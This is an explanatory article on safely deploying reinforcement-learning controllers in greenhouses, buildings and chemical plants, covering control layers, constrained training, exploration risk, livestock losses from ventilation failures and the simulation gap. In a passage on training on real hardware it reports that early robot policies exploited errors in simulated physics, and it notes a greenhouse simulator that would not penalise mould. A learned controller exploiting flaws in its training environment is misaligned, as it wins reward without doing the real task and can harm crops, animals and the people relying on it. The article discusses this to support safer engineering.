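# Safe deployment of learned controllers in physical infrastructure

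## What a learned controller does in a plant

A learned controller is software that chooses settings for physical equipment using a rule it learned from past records or in simulation. A conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. The equipment may be a greenhouse's heating system, an office building's chillers, a chemical reactor or part of a power grid. Engineers call any such installation a "plant".

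Most learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Owners want these controllers because they might save energy or increase yield. But trial and error on a working plant uses up crops and machines, can endanger people, and can go no faster than the plant runs.

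### The layers of a plant

The basic unit of automatic control is the loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, such as air temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target temperature in this case, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, a motor, a burner) applies the correction, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats.

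The usual controller in such a loop is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It takes the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and adds up three weighted terms: the current error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) stresses that performance depends heavily on how these weights are tuned, and that the theory assumes a linear process, one that responds twice as strongly to twice the input. Many loops need only the first term. The greenhouse in *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021) has vents whose percentage opening depends on how far the air temperature is from the setpoint.

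Loops can also be nested. One loop may calculate how warm the heating pipes should be to heat the air, then pass that temperature as the setpoint to a faster loop, which moves the valve. Large chemical plants stack several layers this way. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a scheme in which an optimisation layer picks the most profitable operating point, a supervisory layer steers the process towards it, and PID loops at the bottom carry out the supervisory layer's commands within seconds.

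In a greenhouse or an office building, the supervisory layer is more often a list of rules. *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024), which presents a simulator for testing greenhouse controllers, gives a typical set for tomatoes. The heating comes on when the air drops below 19.5°C in the light period or 16.5°C in the dark. The vents open when the air is 5°C above target or the relative humidity passes 85%. Similar rules govern lamps, screens and carbon dioxide. Building engineers call their version a Sequence of Operations.

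Interlocks are separate from all this. An interlock triggers a protective action when a dangerous condition occurs. For example, if the boiler pressure passes a limit, the interlock cuts off fuel to the burner, regardless of the control software's commands. Engineers often hardwire interlocks so that the response doesn't depend on software. Chemical, refinery and nuclear plants have a more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. NIST describes these systems as often fully independent of ordinary control, so that a fault in one leaves the other working, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

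An interlock protects only what its designers meant it to protect. Cutting the fuel makes the boiler safe, but the crop then cools. Even in a chemical plant, a shutdown has drawbacks because it stops production and puts equipment through abrupt changes, as Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*.

An operator watches the screens, changes setpoints and takes over when something unusual happens. In continuous chemical plants, according to Alhazmi, operators still handle most situations that fall outside the assumptions of the automatic layers. Growers do even more by hand, and judge the climate partly by looking at the crop. So the baseline controller, the existing practice that a learned controller has to beat, is often a mix of simple loops, inherited rules and one experienced person.

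### Where the learned controller sits

A learned controller usually replaces the supervisor and leaves the local loops unchanged. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller used this way in two real cooling plants. Every five minutes, it read about 50 values, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running, and chose 12 settings, which included setpoints and commands to switch equipment on or off. The building's existing management system checked each choice and could change it before it reached the equipment.

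Language models are a newer kind of supervisor, and the arrangement is much the same. Alhazmi put models trained to reason at length in charge of a simulated chemical plant. A model could move nine setpoints within bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had already built, start one of four audited procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not move the valves directly, which was the job of the PI loops underneath (PID without the derivative term). Those loops recalculated the valve positions every 36 seconds, while the model made at most 12 decisions in 48 hours.

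With the learned controller in this position, the local loops keep correcting for gusts of wind and passing clouds between its decisions, and they can hold the last setpoint if it stops sending new ones. They don't protect against a bad setpoint, however, because a well-tuned loop will drive the air to 8°C as accurately as to 20°C. Some designs give up even these advantages by omitting the local loops. In *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the learned controller directly sets heating power, ventilation and carbon dioxide injection in simulated greenhouses.

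### States, actions and rewards in an example greenhouse

A hypothetical greenhouse with invented figures illustrates the vocabulary. It has one heated compartment, where the air is at 20°C on a winter night. Every five minutes, a controller decides how to set the heating and vents, which comes to 288 decisions a day and 25,920 over a 90-day crop. Air below 10°C damages the crop.

The *state* is the information the controller has when it makes a decision: indoor temperature and humidity, the weather outside, the time of day, its previous settings, and sometimes a forecast. This information is only as accurate as the sensors. If a thermometer sticks at 20°C, the controller keeps using that reading while the air cools. The *action* is the choice of heating and vent settings. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and is now usually a neural network.

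After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, a number that scores the last five minutes. For a greenhouse, it is typically the value of the growth minus the cost of energy and carbon dioxide. The sum of rewards over time is the *return*. The controller is trained to achieve a high return, which can mean accepting a poor reward now. This requires an estimate of future rewards, so the *value function* gives the return expected from a given state if the controller keeps following its policy. A greenhouse at 20°C at dusk has a lower value before a freezing night than before a mild one.

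A *constraint* is a limit the controller must respect however much reward lies beyond it. Put together, the task reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}c_{T-1}\big]\le d$$

The goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected return among those whose expected total of violations stays within a budget d. Here r is the reward at a given step, and c measures how far the climate strayed outside its limits at that step. The subscripts count the steps from zero, and T is the number of steps. 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes, including the weather. The discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later steps count for less.

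The discount factor limits how far ahead a learned controller plans. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.995 with five-minute steps, an effective horizon of about 200 steps, or some 16 hours. A reward 24 hours away keeps only 24% of its weight. Tomato fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop, so a reward given at harvest would have almost no influence on one night's heating decision weeks earlier. The controller therefore receives a reward for each small increment of fruit growth.

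Many designs have no separate constraint and instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the climate leaves its range. Liu and colleagues object that someone then has to guess the size of the penalty. If it is too large, training settles on an overly cautious policy that sacrifices yield; if it is too small, the controller allows long spells of bad climate because they increase the reward. In their version, the grower sets the budget d, and training raises the penalty while violations exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below.

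A budget on the average can also allow a rare but severe violation. Suppose the grower of the example greenhouse allows an average of one degree-hour below 10°C per crop, ignoring the discount. One policy lets the air fall to 9.5°C for two hours in every crop. Another keeps 99 crops at or above 10°C and holds the hundredth at 0°C for ten hours, which is 100 degree-hours. Both average exactly one degree-hour per crop, so both meet the budget, but the second will almost certainly destroy a crop. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls constraints of this kind typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

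They also set out a stricter form, which requires the plant to have at least a stated probability of being inside its limits at each step. Over the 25,920 steps of a crop, a 99.9% requirement still permits about 26 steps outside the limits, or a little over two hours, and these could all fall on the same night.

Luo and colleagues distinguish limits on a controller's actions from limits on sensor readings. Limits on actions are easier to keep because the controller chooses its actions. For example, software can guarantee that it never requests a pipe temperature above a set maximum. Air temperature also depends on the weather and the boiler, so the controller can only predict whether it will stay above 10°C. How reliably it keeps that limit depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

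Learning takes a lot of practice. Van Laatum and colleagues trained each policy for four million steps. At five minutes a step, that is 38 years, or about 154 consecutive crops in the example greenhouse, and an untrained controller would have run the early ones. Training of this sort therefore has to happen in a simulator.

### Rules, planning and learning

Anyone can read hand-written rules and say what the plant will do next, but such rules are rarely the cheapest way to run it. Engineers can't write a rule for every case. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller plant has a huge number of possible setpoint combinations, that the best one shifts with weather and load, and that equipment changes with age.

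Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the rules with planning. It uses an explicit model, a set of equations that predict how the plant will respond. At each step, it searches for the best sequence of actions over a limited period, such as the next hour, subject to the limits. The search can directly include a limit such as "air above 10°C". MPC applies only the first action, then measures the plant and plans again from the new state.

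Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before deployment. The trained policy needs only a quick calculation at each step, and engineers do not have to maintain a model simple enough to search in real time. However, training nearly always requires a simulator, so the usual name for these methods, "model-free", is somewhat misleading.

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) finds that the two methods have almost opposite strengths. MPC handles constraints naturally and has a strong theory of stability, but it needs heavy computation while the plant runs. A learned policy runs fast, but it is hard to make it respect constraints, and it tends to do badly in conditions unlike its training. MPC's guarantees hold for the model, and they apply to the plant only as far as the model is accurate.

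Computing time is an obstacle for MPC in greenhouses. With a detailed tomato model of 27 state variables, van Laatum and colleagues could compute plans only one hour ahead, far too short to weigh heating costs against fruit that ripens weeks later. They combined MPC with a learned policy, which indicates the state the greenhouse should be in at the end of the hour, and MPC works out how to get there.

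There is also a respectable case for using neither. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), Skogestad argues that engineers can run complex processes on limited information with PID loops and a few standard additions, such as selectors that switch control to whichever limit currently constrains the process. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), he extended this argument to processes whose limits change and conflict, for which academics had believed only model-based methods like MPC would work. In his lecture slides, *Supervisory control*, he adds that MPC has spread much less than people expected around 1990 and that manual control remains common.

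*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a test of whether a learned controller is worth training. An engineer simulates an ordinary MPC alongside an ideal one that knows every future disturbance. If the ideal version does hardly better, the existing model is good enough and learning has little to add. If it does much better, the engineer checks whether the model's errors are pure noise or follow a pattern that a learner might pick up. On the paper's benchmarks, the test reliably identified problems where reinforcement learning brought no measurable gain, up to 21 times faster than training a controller.

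Tuning the existing rules is probably the right place for a plant owner to begin. A learned controller that outperforms neglected rules may do no better than those same rules after an afternoon of tuning, and well-tuned rules carry much less risk.

### The order of work

If a learned controller still seems justified after that comparison, engineers first assess what the worst sequence of settings could do to the crop, the machines or the people nearby, and whether anyone would have time to undo it. This assessment determines how much caution the later steps need. They then train the controller away from the plant and set its limits, normally with a safety filter that checks each proposed action and a backup controller that can take over. They arrange human override before the controller operates any equipment, because an operator is most likely to need it in the first hours of live operation.

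Control then passes to the software in stages. In the first stage, the software receives data but controls nothing. Monitoring continues for as long as the controller runs, because a policy that suited the greenhouse last winter may not suit it this year if the boiler has lost efficiency or the grower has changed varieties.

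## Judging the risk and cost of training on the live system

A reinforcement learning controller learns through exploration, which means trying actions whose effects are uncertain. A bad trial on a working plant moves a real valve, and the owner pays for the consequences, whereas a bad trial in a simulator wastes only a moment of computing time. The cost to the owner varies greatly between plants and between actions within the same plant.

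### Random early actions

A controller that starts with no knowledge takes close to random actions at first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control* (Thorat, Singh and Nayek, 2025) simulated a controller learning to damp a structure's vibration during an earthquake by pushing against the structure. The structure was a single mass on a spring, with a damper, and the controller chose a new force 50 times a second. Early in training, the mass accelerated far more violently than it did with no controller, because random pushes can add energy to a structure as well as remove it.

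Their remedy was to run a conventional controller alongside the learner. They used a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which calculates a force from the structure's position and velocity, given a linear model of how the structure moves. The total force was

$$u = f_\theta(s) + \alpha f_\psi(x,\dot{x})$$

where $f_\theta(s)$ is the learner's force in state s, $f_\psi(x,\dot{x})$ is the LQR's force at position x and velocity ẋ, and α sets how much of the LQR's force to add. They fixed α at 0.5.

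An LQR normally needs an accurate model, and reinforcement learning was attractive because it didn't require one. Thorat and colleagues therefore gave the LQR a model with arbitrary values: a mass of 1.6 instead of 1, a stiffness of 181 instead of 100, and damping with the wrong sign. The LQR still reduced the shaking. When it guided the learner, the mass accelerated much less during training than it did under the unguided learner. After training, the combination outperformed the LQR alone and used less force.

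This experiment used one simulated mass and one wrong model, and the paper leaves hardware tests to future work. The wrong model also correctly included the most important fact, that a displaced spring pulls back. Engineers don't always know the direction of an effect. Opening a greenhouse vent cools the air on most days but warms it when the air outside is hotter, so a conventional controller that ignored this would sometimes heat the greenhouse when it needed cooling.

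There is another weakness in the design: the learner's random force acts at full strength from the first step. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, take a weighted average of the two controllers' actions instead:

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{reg}} + (1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{rl}}$$

Here $a_{\text{reg}}$ comes from an MPC with the safety limits built in, and $a_{\text{rl}}$ comes from the learner. The weight β(s) starts close to 1 in every state, so the MPC almost entirely determines the action at first. The weight falls as the learner improves, but stays high in states the learner has rarely visited. In simulated tasks, this kept the system safe throughout training, even when parameters in the MPC's model were off by more than 60%.

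### Irreversible damage

Tian and colleagues designed their method for "single-life" systems, which have to stay safe from the first trial. Their example is a patient receiving doses of a drug, but a greenhouse crop is also a single-life system. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) pointed out that some real actions do permanent harm, yet the learning algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them. A greenhouse controller of this kind would learn that cold kills tomatoes only by exposing the crop to lethal cold, which would leave no plants for further training.

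Robots have a milder version of the problem. A fall may break something, and no one can reset the robot as they would a simulation, but a laboratory can repair it after an occasional fall, whereas a grower who loses the crop loses the season. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) hand control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a region its designers consider safe. On three simulated robots, their method cut falls during training by factors of 21, 43 and 255 compared with a standard algorithm. On one of the three, 8.7% of recovery attempts still ended in a fall.

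### The odds in the example greenhouse

Suppose the controller in the example greenhouse explores in the simplest way. It follows its current policy for 95% of decisions and picks a random heating and vent setting for the other 5%. With 288 decisions a day, that makes about 14 random actions a day and 1,296 over the 90-day crop. Suppose also that one random action in 1,000 is harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action during the crop is then

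$$1 - 0.999^{1296} \approx 0.73$$

or about 73%. Cutting exploration to 1% of decisions lowers the risk to 23%. To bring it down to 1% without exploring less, the grower would need a plant on which only one random action in about 129,000 does harm.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much damage a harmful action does. Suppose each crop sells for €100,000 and a trained controller would save €2,000 of heating per crop. If each harmful action spoils 2% of the crop, exploration during one crop costs about €2,600 on average, and the savings repay it during the second crop afterwards. If a harmful action kills the whole crop, the expected loss is about €73,000, which takes 36 crops, or roughly nine years, to repay.

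Harmful actions are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the season. If they all fall on ten freezing nights, suspending exploration on those nights removes the risk and gives up only about 72 of the 1,296 random actions, less than 6% of the trials. But the controller then learns nothing new about freezing nights, when its decisions matter most.

Scattered random actions are also a poor way to learn about slow effects. The chance that any given half-hour consists entirely of random actions is less than one in 60 million, so the controller would almost never collect data on how a steadily cooler night affects the crop. That requires a deliberate trial lasting a whole night or many nights in a row, which exposes the crop to cooler temperatures for longer.

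### Wear, slow data and late results

Exploration can wear out machines even when no single action breaks them. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot for learning directly on hardware, built with unusually large motors because the motors and gearboxes had to tolerate random movement. Few owners choose a chiller or boiler for its ability to withstand exploration.

Real equipment also produces data slowly. In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024), a soft-robot platform completed 125,402 steps in 7.25 days, or about five seconds a step, before a hardware failure interrupted its longest session. A greenhouse that took five minutes a step would need about 14 months to complete the same number.

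Most of those greenhouse steps would provide little information about yield. Over 90 days, the controller collects 25,920 records of settings and climate but only one harvest result, and a poor harvest doesn't show which decisions caused it. Rewarding each increment of growth, as van Laatum and colleagues did in simulation, gives earlier feedback. But growers don't weigh fruit every five minutes, so in a real greenhouse the increments would be estimates.

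Operators also can't run the same day twice to see how another policy would have done. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), who are developing a learned controller for hotel cooling, note in *From Data to Valves* that a building runs one control system at a time, so any saving has to be calculated against an estimate. They fit a statistical model to days when the conventional system was in charge, use it to predict how much energy that system would have consumed on later days, and subtract the metered energy. In one hotel, the model's prediction came within 0.07% of actual consumption over 46 days not used to fit it.

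That accuracy is encouraging for energy. Comparing harvests would be much slower, because growing ten crops under each of two policies, one after another, would take about five years.

Short field trials leave a lot of uncertainty even about energy savings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of each method in the same occupied house in Indiana. After adjustment for weather, the estimated savings in heat pump energy, compared with a constant setpoint, were 20.9% for reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%) and 18.1% for model predictive control (4.4% to 30.9%). The intervals overlap so much that two months of live operation did not show which method saved more energy.

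The physical system changes during training as leaves grow, filters clog and pumps lose efficiency. Williams (2026) writes in *Ventilation System Maintenance* that in poultry barns, relatively minor faults such as dust on the fans reduce a margin for error that is already smaller than many farmers realise. A trial that was harmless in spring may therefore be dangerous in August, and the controller's sensor readings may not show the difference.

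### A list of obstacles from 2019

Researchers at Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind had set out most of these difficulties by 2019. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, asked why methods that had mastered games were spreading so slowly to real systems, and listed nine obstacles:

1. The controller may have to learn from fixed logs that another controller left behind.
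2. Learning on the real system has to succeed with few samples.
3. There are many measurements and many possible actions, often on continuous scales.
4. Some safety limits allow no violations, or hardly any.
5. Part of the system's state is hidden, or the system changes over time.
6. The goal is vague, mixes several aims or has to account for risk.
7. Operators want to understand the policy and its actions.
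8. The controller has to compute each action in time.
9. Actuators, sensors and rewards respond with long or unknown delays.

Several of these problems make one another worse. Because exploration on a real system has to be cautious, the logs cover only a narrow range of conditions. They seldom contain safety violations, so a controller that learns from them has few examples of what to avoid. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that in many cases the operators never specified the safety limits, because everyone took them for granted.

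A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), added all the obstacles except the demand for explanations to simulated tasks. Two leading algorithms of the day failed quickly when several obstacles occurred together, even in mild form.

Some items on the list are now less of a problem than others. Computing time is not a major concern for a facility that needs one decision every five minutes, and learning from logs has become practical enough that Ali and colleagues do it overnight on a small computer in the building. But better algorithms can't make tomatoes ripen sooner or provide a second copy of the facility. Wang and Hong's 2020 review, cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings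 had put a controller into a real building.

### Losses from ordinary control failures

Farms have a long record of losses from climate control failures. The reports below show how quickly harm follows when fans or vents operate incorrectly, whatever the cause, though none of them mentions a learned controller.

On a warm day in May 2020, 27,249 chickens died in a shed in Nottinghamshire that held about 50,000. According to the BBC's *Firm fined over death of more than 27,000 chickens*, a "computer malfunction" closed the air inlets and a second ventilation system failed to open, which sealed the building. The alarm sounded at 37°C, although investigators said the farm should have set it to 27°C, and the birds were dead by the time staff got in.

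A crime in Nova Scotia in July 2026 came close to an experiment. On a Friday night, an intruder switched off the fans on one floor of a two-storey barn (The Canadian Press, *Intruder shut off barn's ventilation fans, killing 10,000 chickens*, 2026). By morning that floor had reached 37°C, too hot for its 10,000 birds to survive, while the birds on the other floor were unharmed. A controller that held the fans off all night would have had the same effect.

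Power cuts led to the largest of these losses. In November 2019, 180,000 chickens died near Auckland when the alarm failed because an internet router had no backup power, according to a release by the campaign group SAFE on the New Zealand news site Scoop. ARIA, the French government's accident database, records that 234 pigs suffocated after a thunderstorm cut the power and the building's automatic opening malfunctioned. In Nordhausen, Germany, 2,460 pigs died after a ventilation defect, and the alarm apparently did not work either, according to the German Animal Welfare Federation's *Around 2500 pigs die in Nordhausen*.

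Greenhouse crops can be lost almost as quickly. *Crop Fries and Dies* (Vogrincic, 2018) describes a New Zealand grower whose vents failed and stayed shut, and the heat killed a tomato crop three weeks before picking. Other damage builds up slowly. MMJDaily's *Grower alleges millions worth of crop loss due to defective greenhouse* reports on a lawsuit in which a grower blames motor failures, poor humidity control and other faults for mould that allegedly cost more than $8.5 million.

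No learned controllers appear in this record, but that is weak reassurance because so few of them run farms. A learned controller that operates the same fans and vents could cause the same losses.

### Rating a site

An owner can judge the risk before choosing any algorithm, in five steps.

Judging the risk of training on the live system requires a list of what can go wrong. Greenhouse Grower's *How Smarter Heating and Cooling Controls Reduce Greenhouse Risk* advises growers to identify the components whose failure would immediately threaten the plants, and to set alert thresholds by what the crop tolerates. For a learned controller, the list also has to include bad commands to working equipment. It should cover sequences of commands too, because a setting that is harmless for five minutes may kill the plants if it is held for five hours.

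**Estimate how fast the harm arrives.** For air temperature, a simple cooling formula gives a first estimate:

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{limit}}-T_{\text{out}}}$$

Here t is the time until the air reaches its limit, the temperatures are those inside, outside and at the limit, and τ measures how slowly the building loses heat. Suppose the example greenhouse has a τ of two hours with the vents shut, and it is −5°C outside. If the heating stops, the air falls from 20°C to 10°C in about an hour. If the vents are also open and τ drops to half an hour, the same fall takes 15 minutes, during which the controller makes three decisions.

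The owner should compare these times with how long a person needs to notice, arrive and act. Vogrincic recalls an earlier power cut in which opening one vent by hand took around 15 minutes, even with people and tools already on site.

**The risk of a trial depends partly on whether its effects can be undone.** Turning the heating off for one five-minute trial cools the example greenhouse by about 1°C, which the boiler can make up. The greater danger is that the heating stays off because a valve sticks or the policy keeps choosing the same action. Mould is hard to reverse because the settings that caused it may be days old by the time anyone sees it.

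**Whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on who bears the loss.** Growers may choose to risk their own crop, but the risk is harder to justify when the loss falls on farm animals, pickers in an overheated greenhouse or tenants in a cold flat. They gain little from the experiment, and the workers and tenants may not have agreed to it.

A single rating for the whole site is too crude for deciding which actions the controller may explore. The table rates five trials in the example greenhouse, using the invented figures above.

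| Trial | Possible harm | Time to harm | Reversible? | Who bears it | Explore live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night target 1°C below the grower's usual | Slower growth | Days | Mostly | Grower | Yes |
| Higher humidity target | Mould | Days to weeks | Barely, once it spreads | Grower | Only with regular crop inspections |
| Heating off on a freezing night | Cold damage | About an hour | No | Grower | No |
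| Heating off and vents open on a freezing night | Cold damage | About 15 minutes | No | Grower | No |
| Vents shut on a hot, sunny day | Cooked crop, heat stress | Minutes to hours | No | Grower and pickers | No |

Timing can change a rating. Between crops, the grower can test how the empty greenhouse heats and cools for little more than the price of the fuel. The results won't fully apply to a planted greenhouse, because plants shade the floor and release water vapour, but they will give a better value for τ.

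### The case for training on the real plant

Some engineers train on real equipment anyway, with good reason, because in many cases there is no adequate simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite data-centre cooling as too complex to model properly, and note that other systems vary so much that modelling each one would be impractical. Mulayim and colleagues make an economic argument about houses, which is that if every building needs its own accurate simulator, reinforcement learning brings back the engineering work it was supposed to save.

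A controller trained in a poor simulator can also learn the wrong actions. The Open Ant's designers found in early experiments that policies exploited errors in the simulated physics, which can't happen when the robot learns on its own hardware. Ali and colleagues built a simulator from a hotel's records, in which open cooling valves coincided with hot rooms because the existing controller opens the valve when a room is hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced that pattern instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. They abandoned the simulator, but they also had "no licence to explore" in the hotel, so their current controller learns from recorded operation and has run only in shadow mode, without control of the valves.

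Training on hardware can be quick when trials are short. In *Learning to Control DC Motor for Micromobility in Real Time* (2021), a controller for a golf-cart motor learned its task on the hardware in 10 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineers still used a simulator to choose some training settings and to avoid damaging the motor. They warned that a cart controlled by a bad policy could endanger people nearby.

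The house in Indiana is a closer match for a greenhouse. Mulayim and colleagues used no simulator. Their controller first learned to imitate the house's past operation, then adapted while people lived there. They estimate that a new house would need about six days of work with this method and nine with MPC. The house was cooler under their controller, especially at the start, and occupants complained of discomfort three times, once during the early adaptation and twice midway through the month. Occupants can report that they are cold, and the house can be warmed again within hours.

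The argument for live training is strong when trials are fast and mistakes are easy to undo, as when a greenhouse controller tries a night one degree cooler than usual. It doesn't justify starting with random actions on a plant that has years of operating records, because the controller could learn from those records first. The designers of the cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested did this, training it offline because exploring a live building is, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), "expensive and unsafe".

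## Building a cautious first policy

A controller that can't start with random actions on the plant can get its first policy by training in a simulator, copying whoever runs the plant now, learning from past records, or learning on the plant while the baseline controller makes most decisions. In each case the engineer wants a conservative policy, which chooses actions that are well supported by data or close to existing practice, even when others look better on average.

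### Training in a simulator

A simulator calculates the next state and the reward after each action, so a policy can train in it as it would on the real system, but much faster. GreenLight-Gym, the tomato greenhouse simulator that van Laatum and colleagues built, calculates more than 1,800 steps a second on one processor core. At that speed, simulating the example greenhouse's 90-day crop takes about 14 seconds.

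No simulator matches the real system exactly. One common precaution is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy must cope with many plausible systems. Van Laatum and colleagues varied 28 of the 208 parameters in the greenhouse simulator GreenLight-Gym, those that describe the crop, by up to 30% either way. They then ran two learned controllers and a set of hand-written rules for 60 simulated days. The learned controllers did better than the rules at every level of variation, but the rules were a weak baseline. They lost about €5 per square metre even with no variation, possibly because they ran the lamps when electricity cost more than the extra fruit was worth. Van Laatum and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would have made the rules more competitive.

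The simulator also drew new parameter values at every five-minute step, which makes the test easier than it sounds because the errors mostly average out. A parameter drawn uniformly from within 30% either way has a standard deviation of about 17%, but the standard deviation of its average over a day's 288 draws is only 1%. A real crop that grows more slowly than the model predicts will probably do so all season. Drawing one set of values for each simulated crop would better prepare a policy for that.

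This first experiment used weather from the same spring of 2010 for both training and testing, so a good score doesn't show that the policy could handle a different spring. Van Laatum and colleagues addressed this in a later study that combined a learned policy with one-hour MPC planning. They trained the policy on April and May weather from 2013 to 2018, then tested it on 25 days from other years. The combined controller scored 54% higher than the policy alone on profit minus penalties for bad climate. It produced the same fruit revenue while spending 27% less on heating, and humidity penalties fell by almost half, so the policy alone was wasting heat and letting the air get too humid on unfamiliar days.

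Even this test was fairly easy, because each run lasted one spring day, the controllers received perfect weather forecasts, and the runs used a simulator instead of a real greenhouse. Before trusting such a policy, a grower would want to see how it handles the coldest week on record with an inaccurate forecast.

### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real plant respond to the same action. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey covering particle accelerator control, attributes the gap to errors in the simulator's physics from the start and to later drift in the real machine that the simulator does not reflect.

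A house in Madrid provides a detailed example. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, describe a controller that trained only in a simulated copy of the house. It then ran the real heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026 with people living there. Every half hour, it chose the temperature of the heating water and which rooms' valves to open. Rooms stayed close to the ranges the occupants had chosen, although sunshine often pushed them to the upper limit or past it while the valves were shut. The trial turned up these differences:

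| In the simulator | In the house | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate heat from the sun | Sun through a large glass front overheated rooms | Nothing specific; this remained a main source of error |
| Readings of diffuse sunlight and of water returning to the heat pump | No sensors for either | Retrained the controller without them |
| Outdoor humidity and sunlight from a standard weather file | Clearly different measurements | Changed the simulated weather |
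| No steam from showers | Bursts of humidity that spread through open bathroom doors | Extended the building model |
| Valves respond at once | Valves took one to two minutes, and lost Wi-Fi could delay a command until the next decision | Judged the valve delay negligible |
| Only the controller adjusts the heating | Impatient occupants changed the settings repeatedly | Gave advice, which occupants did not always follow |

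The controller never learned directly from the house, but the engineers used what they observed there to correct the simulator. Manjavacas and colleagues did not run an ordinary controller in the house for comparison, and the weather was mild. The trial therefore shows that the policy could transfer to the house in spring, but not whether it saved energy or could manage a cold January.

Transfer from simulation can also fail. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a physical test platform to which a simulator-trained controller did not transfer effectively. A controller trained on the platform itself could operate it, but performed poorly.

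Some gaps in a simulator affect the goal a policy is trained to pursue. GreenLight does not model how crop disease reduces yield, so a policy that kept the air damp to save heat would lose no reward for the resulting mould. Van Laatum and colleagues therefore added a penalty for relative humidity above 90%, which they could do only because they knew the model left out disease.

The broadest comparison of the many proposed remedies comes from traffic-light control. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on ten simulated road networks, using a second simulator in place of real streets and introducing one kind of error at a time. Delays between a command and the signal change harmed performance the most, but were among the easiest errors to correct. The successful methods predicted what the traffic would look like when the delayed command took effect. Training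 with the delay, without such predictions, recovered much less of the lost performance.

Methods that estimated what had changed generally did better than methods that tried to make the policy insensitive to change, such as domain randomisation. But when Al Rafi and colleagues altered how vehicles accelerate and follow one another, estimating the new behaviour worked about as well as randomising it. When traffic sensors failed, even the best remedy sometimes made the controller perform worse than it did with no remedy.

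This is a reason for a plant owner to measure what they can before randomising the rest. Timing how long the boiler takes to warm the pipes, for example, takes little effort. But several of the successful traffic methods also needed practice runs on the "real" side, up to 100 of them. If each run were a whole crop, a greenhouse with four crops a year would need 25 years to complete 100 runs.

### Copying the current controller

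Imitation doesn't need a simulator, so it avoids the work of modelling every building separately. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes this work as an obstacle to wider use.

The simplest form is behaviour cloning. The engineer pairs each state in past records with the action that the grower or baseline controller chose, then trains a network to predict the action from the state. Training uses no reward. If the baseline works, a faithful copy, unlike the policies most other methods produce, should work about as well from its first day.

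The expert can also be a slow program. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes how engineers train a network to reproduce the decisions an MPC makes offline in many different states. The network runs faster than the MPC and always takes the same time. Because the network only approximates the MPC, it may break a limit that the MPC would have kept, and researchers are still working on how to prevent this.

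Small errors in a cloned controller can compound over time. Suppose the controller heats slightly less than the grower would, and the greenhouse drifts down to 13°C. The grower never let that happen, so the records contain no example of how to recover, and the controller's output is unreliable. A bad output takes the greenhouse further from anything in the records. Engineers can reduce the problem by asking the grower what to do in such states and adding the answers to the training data.

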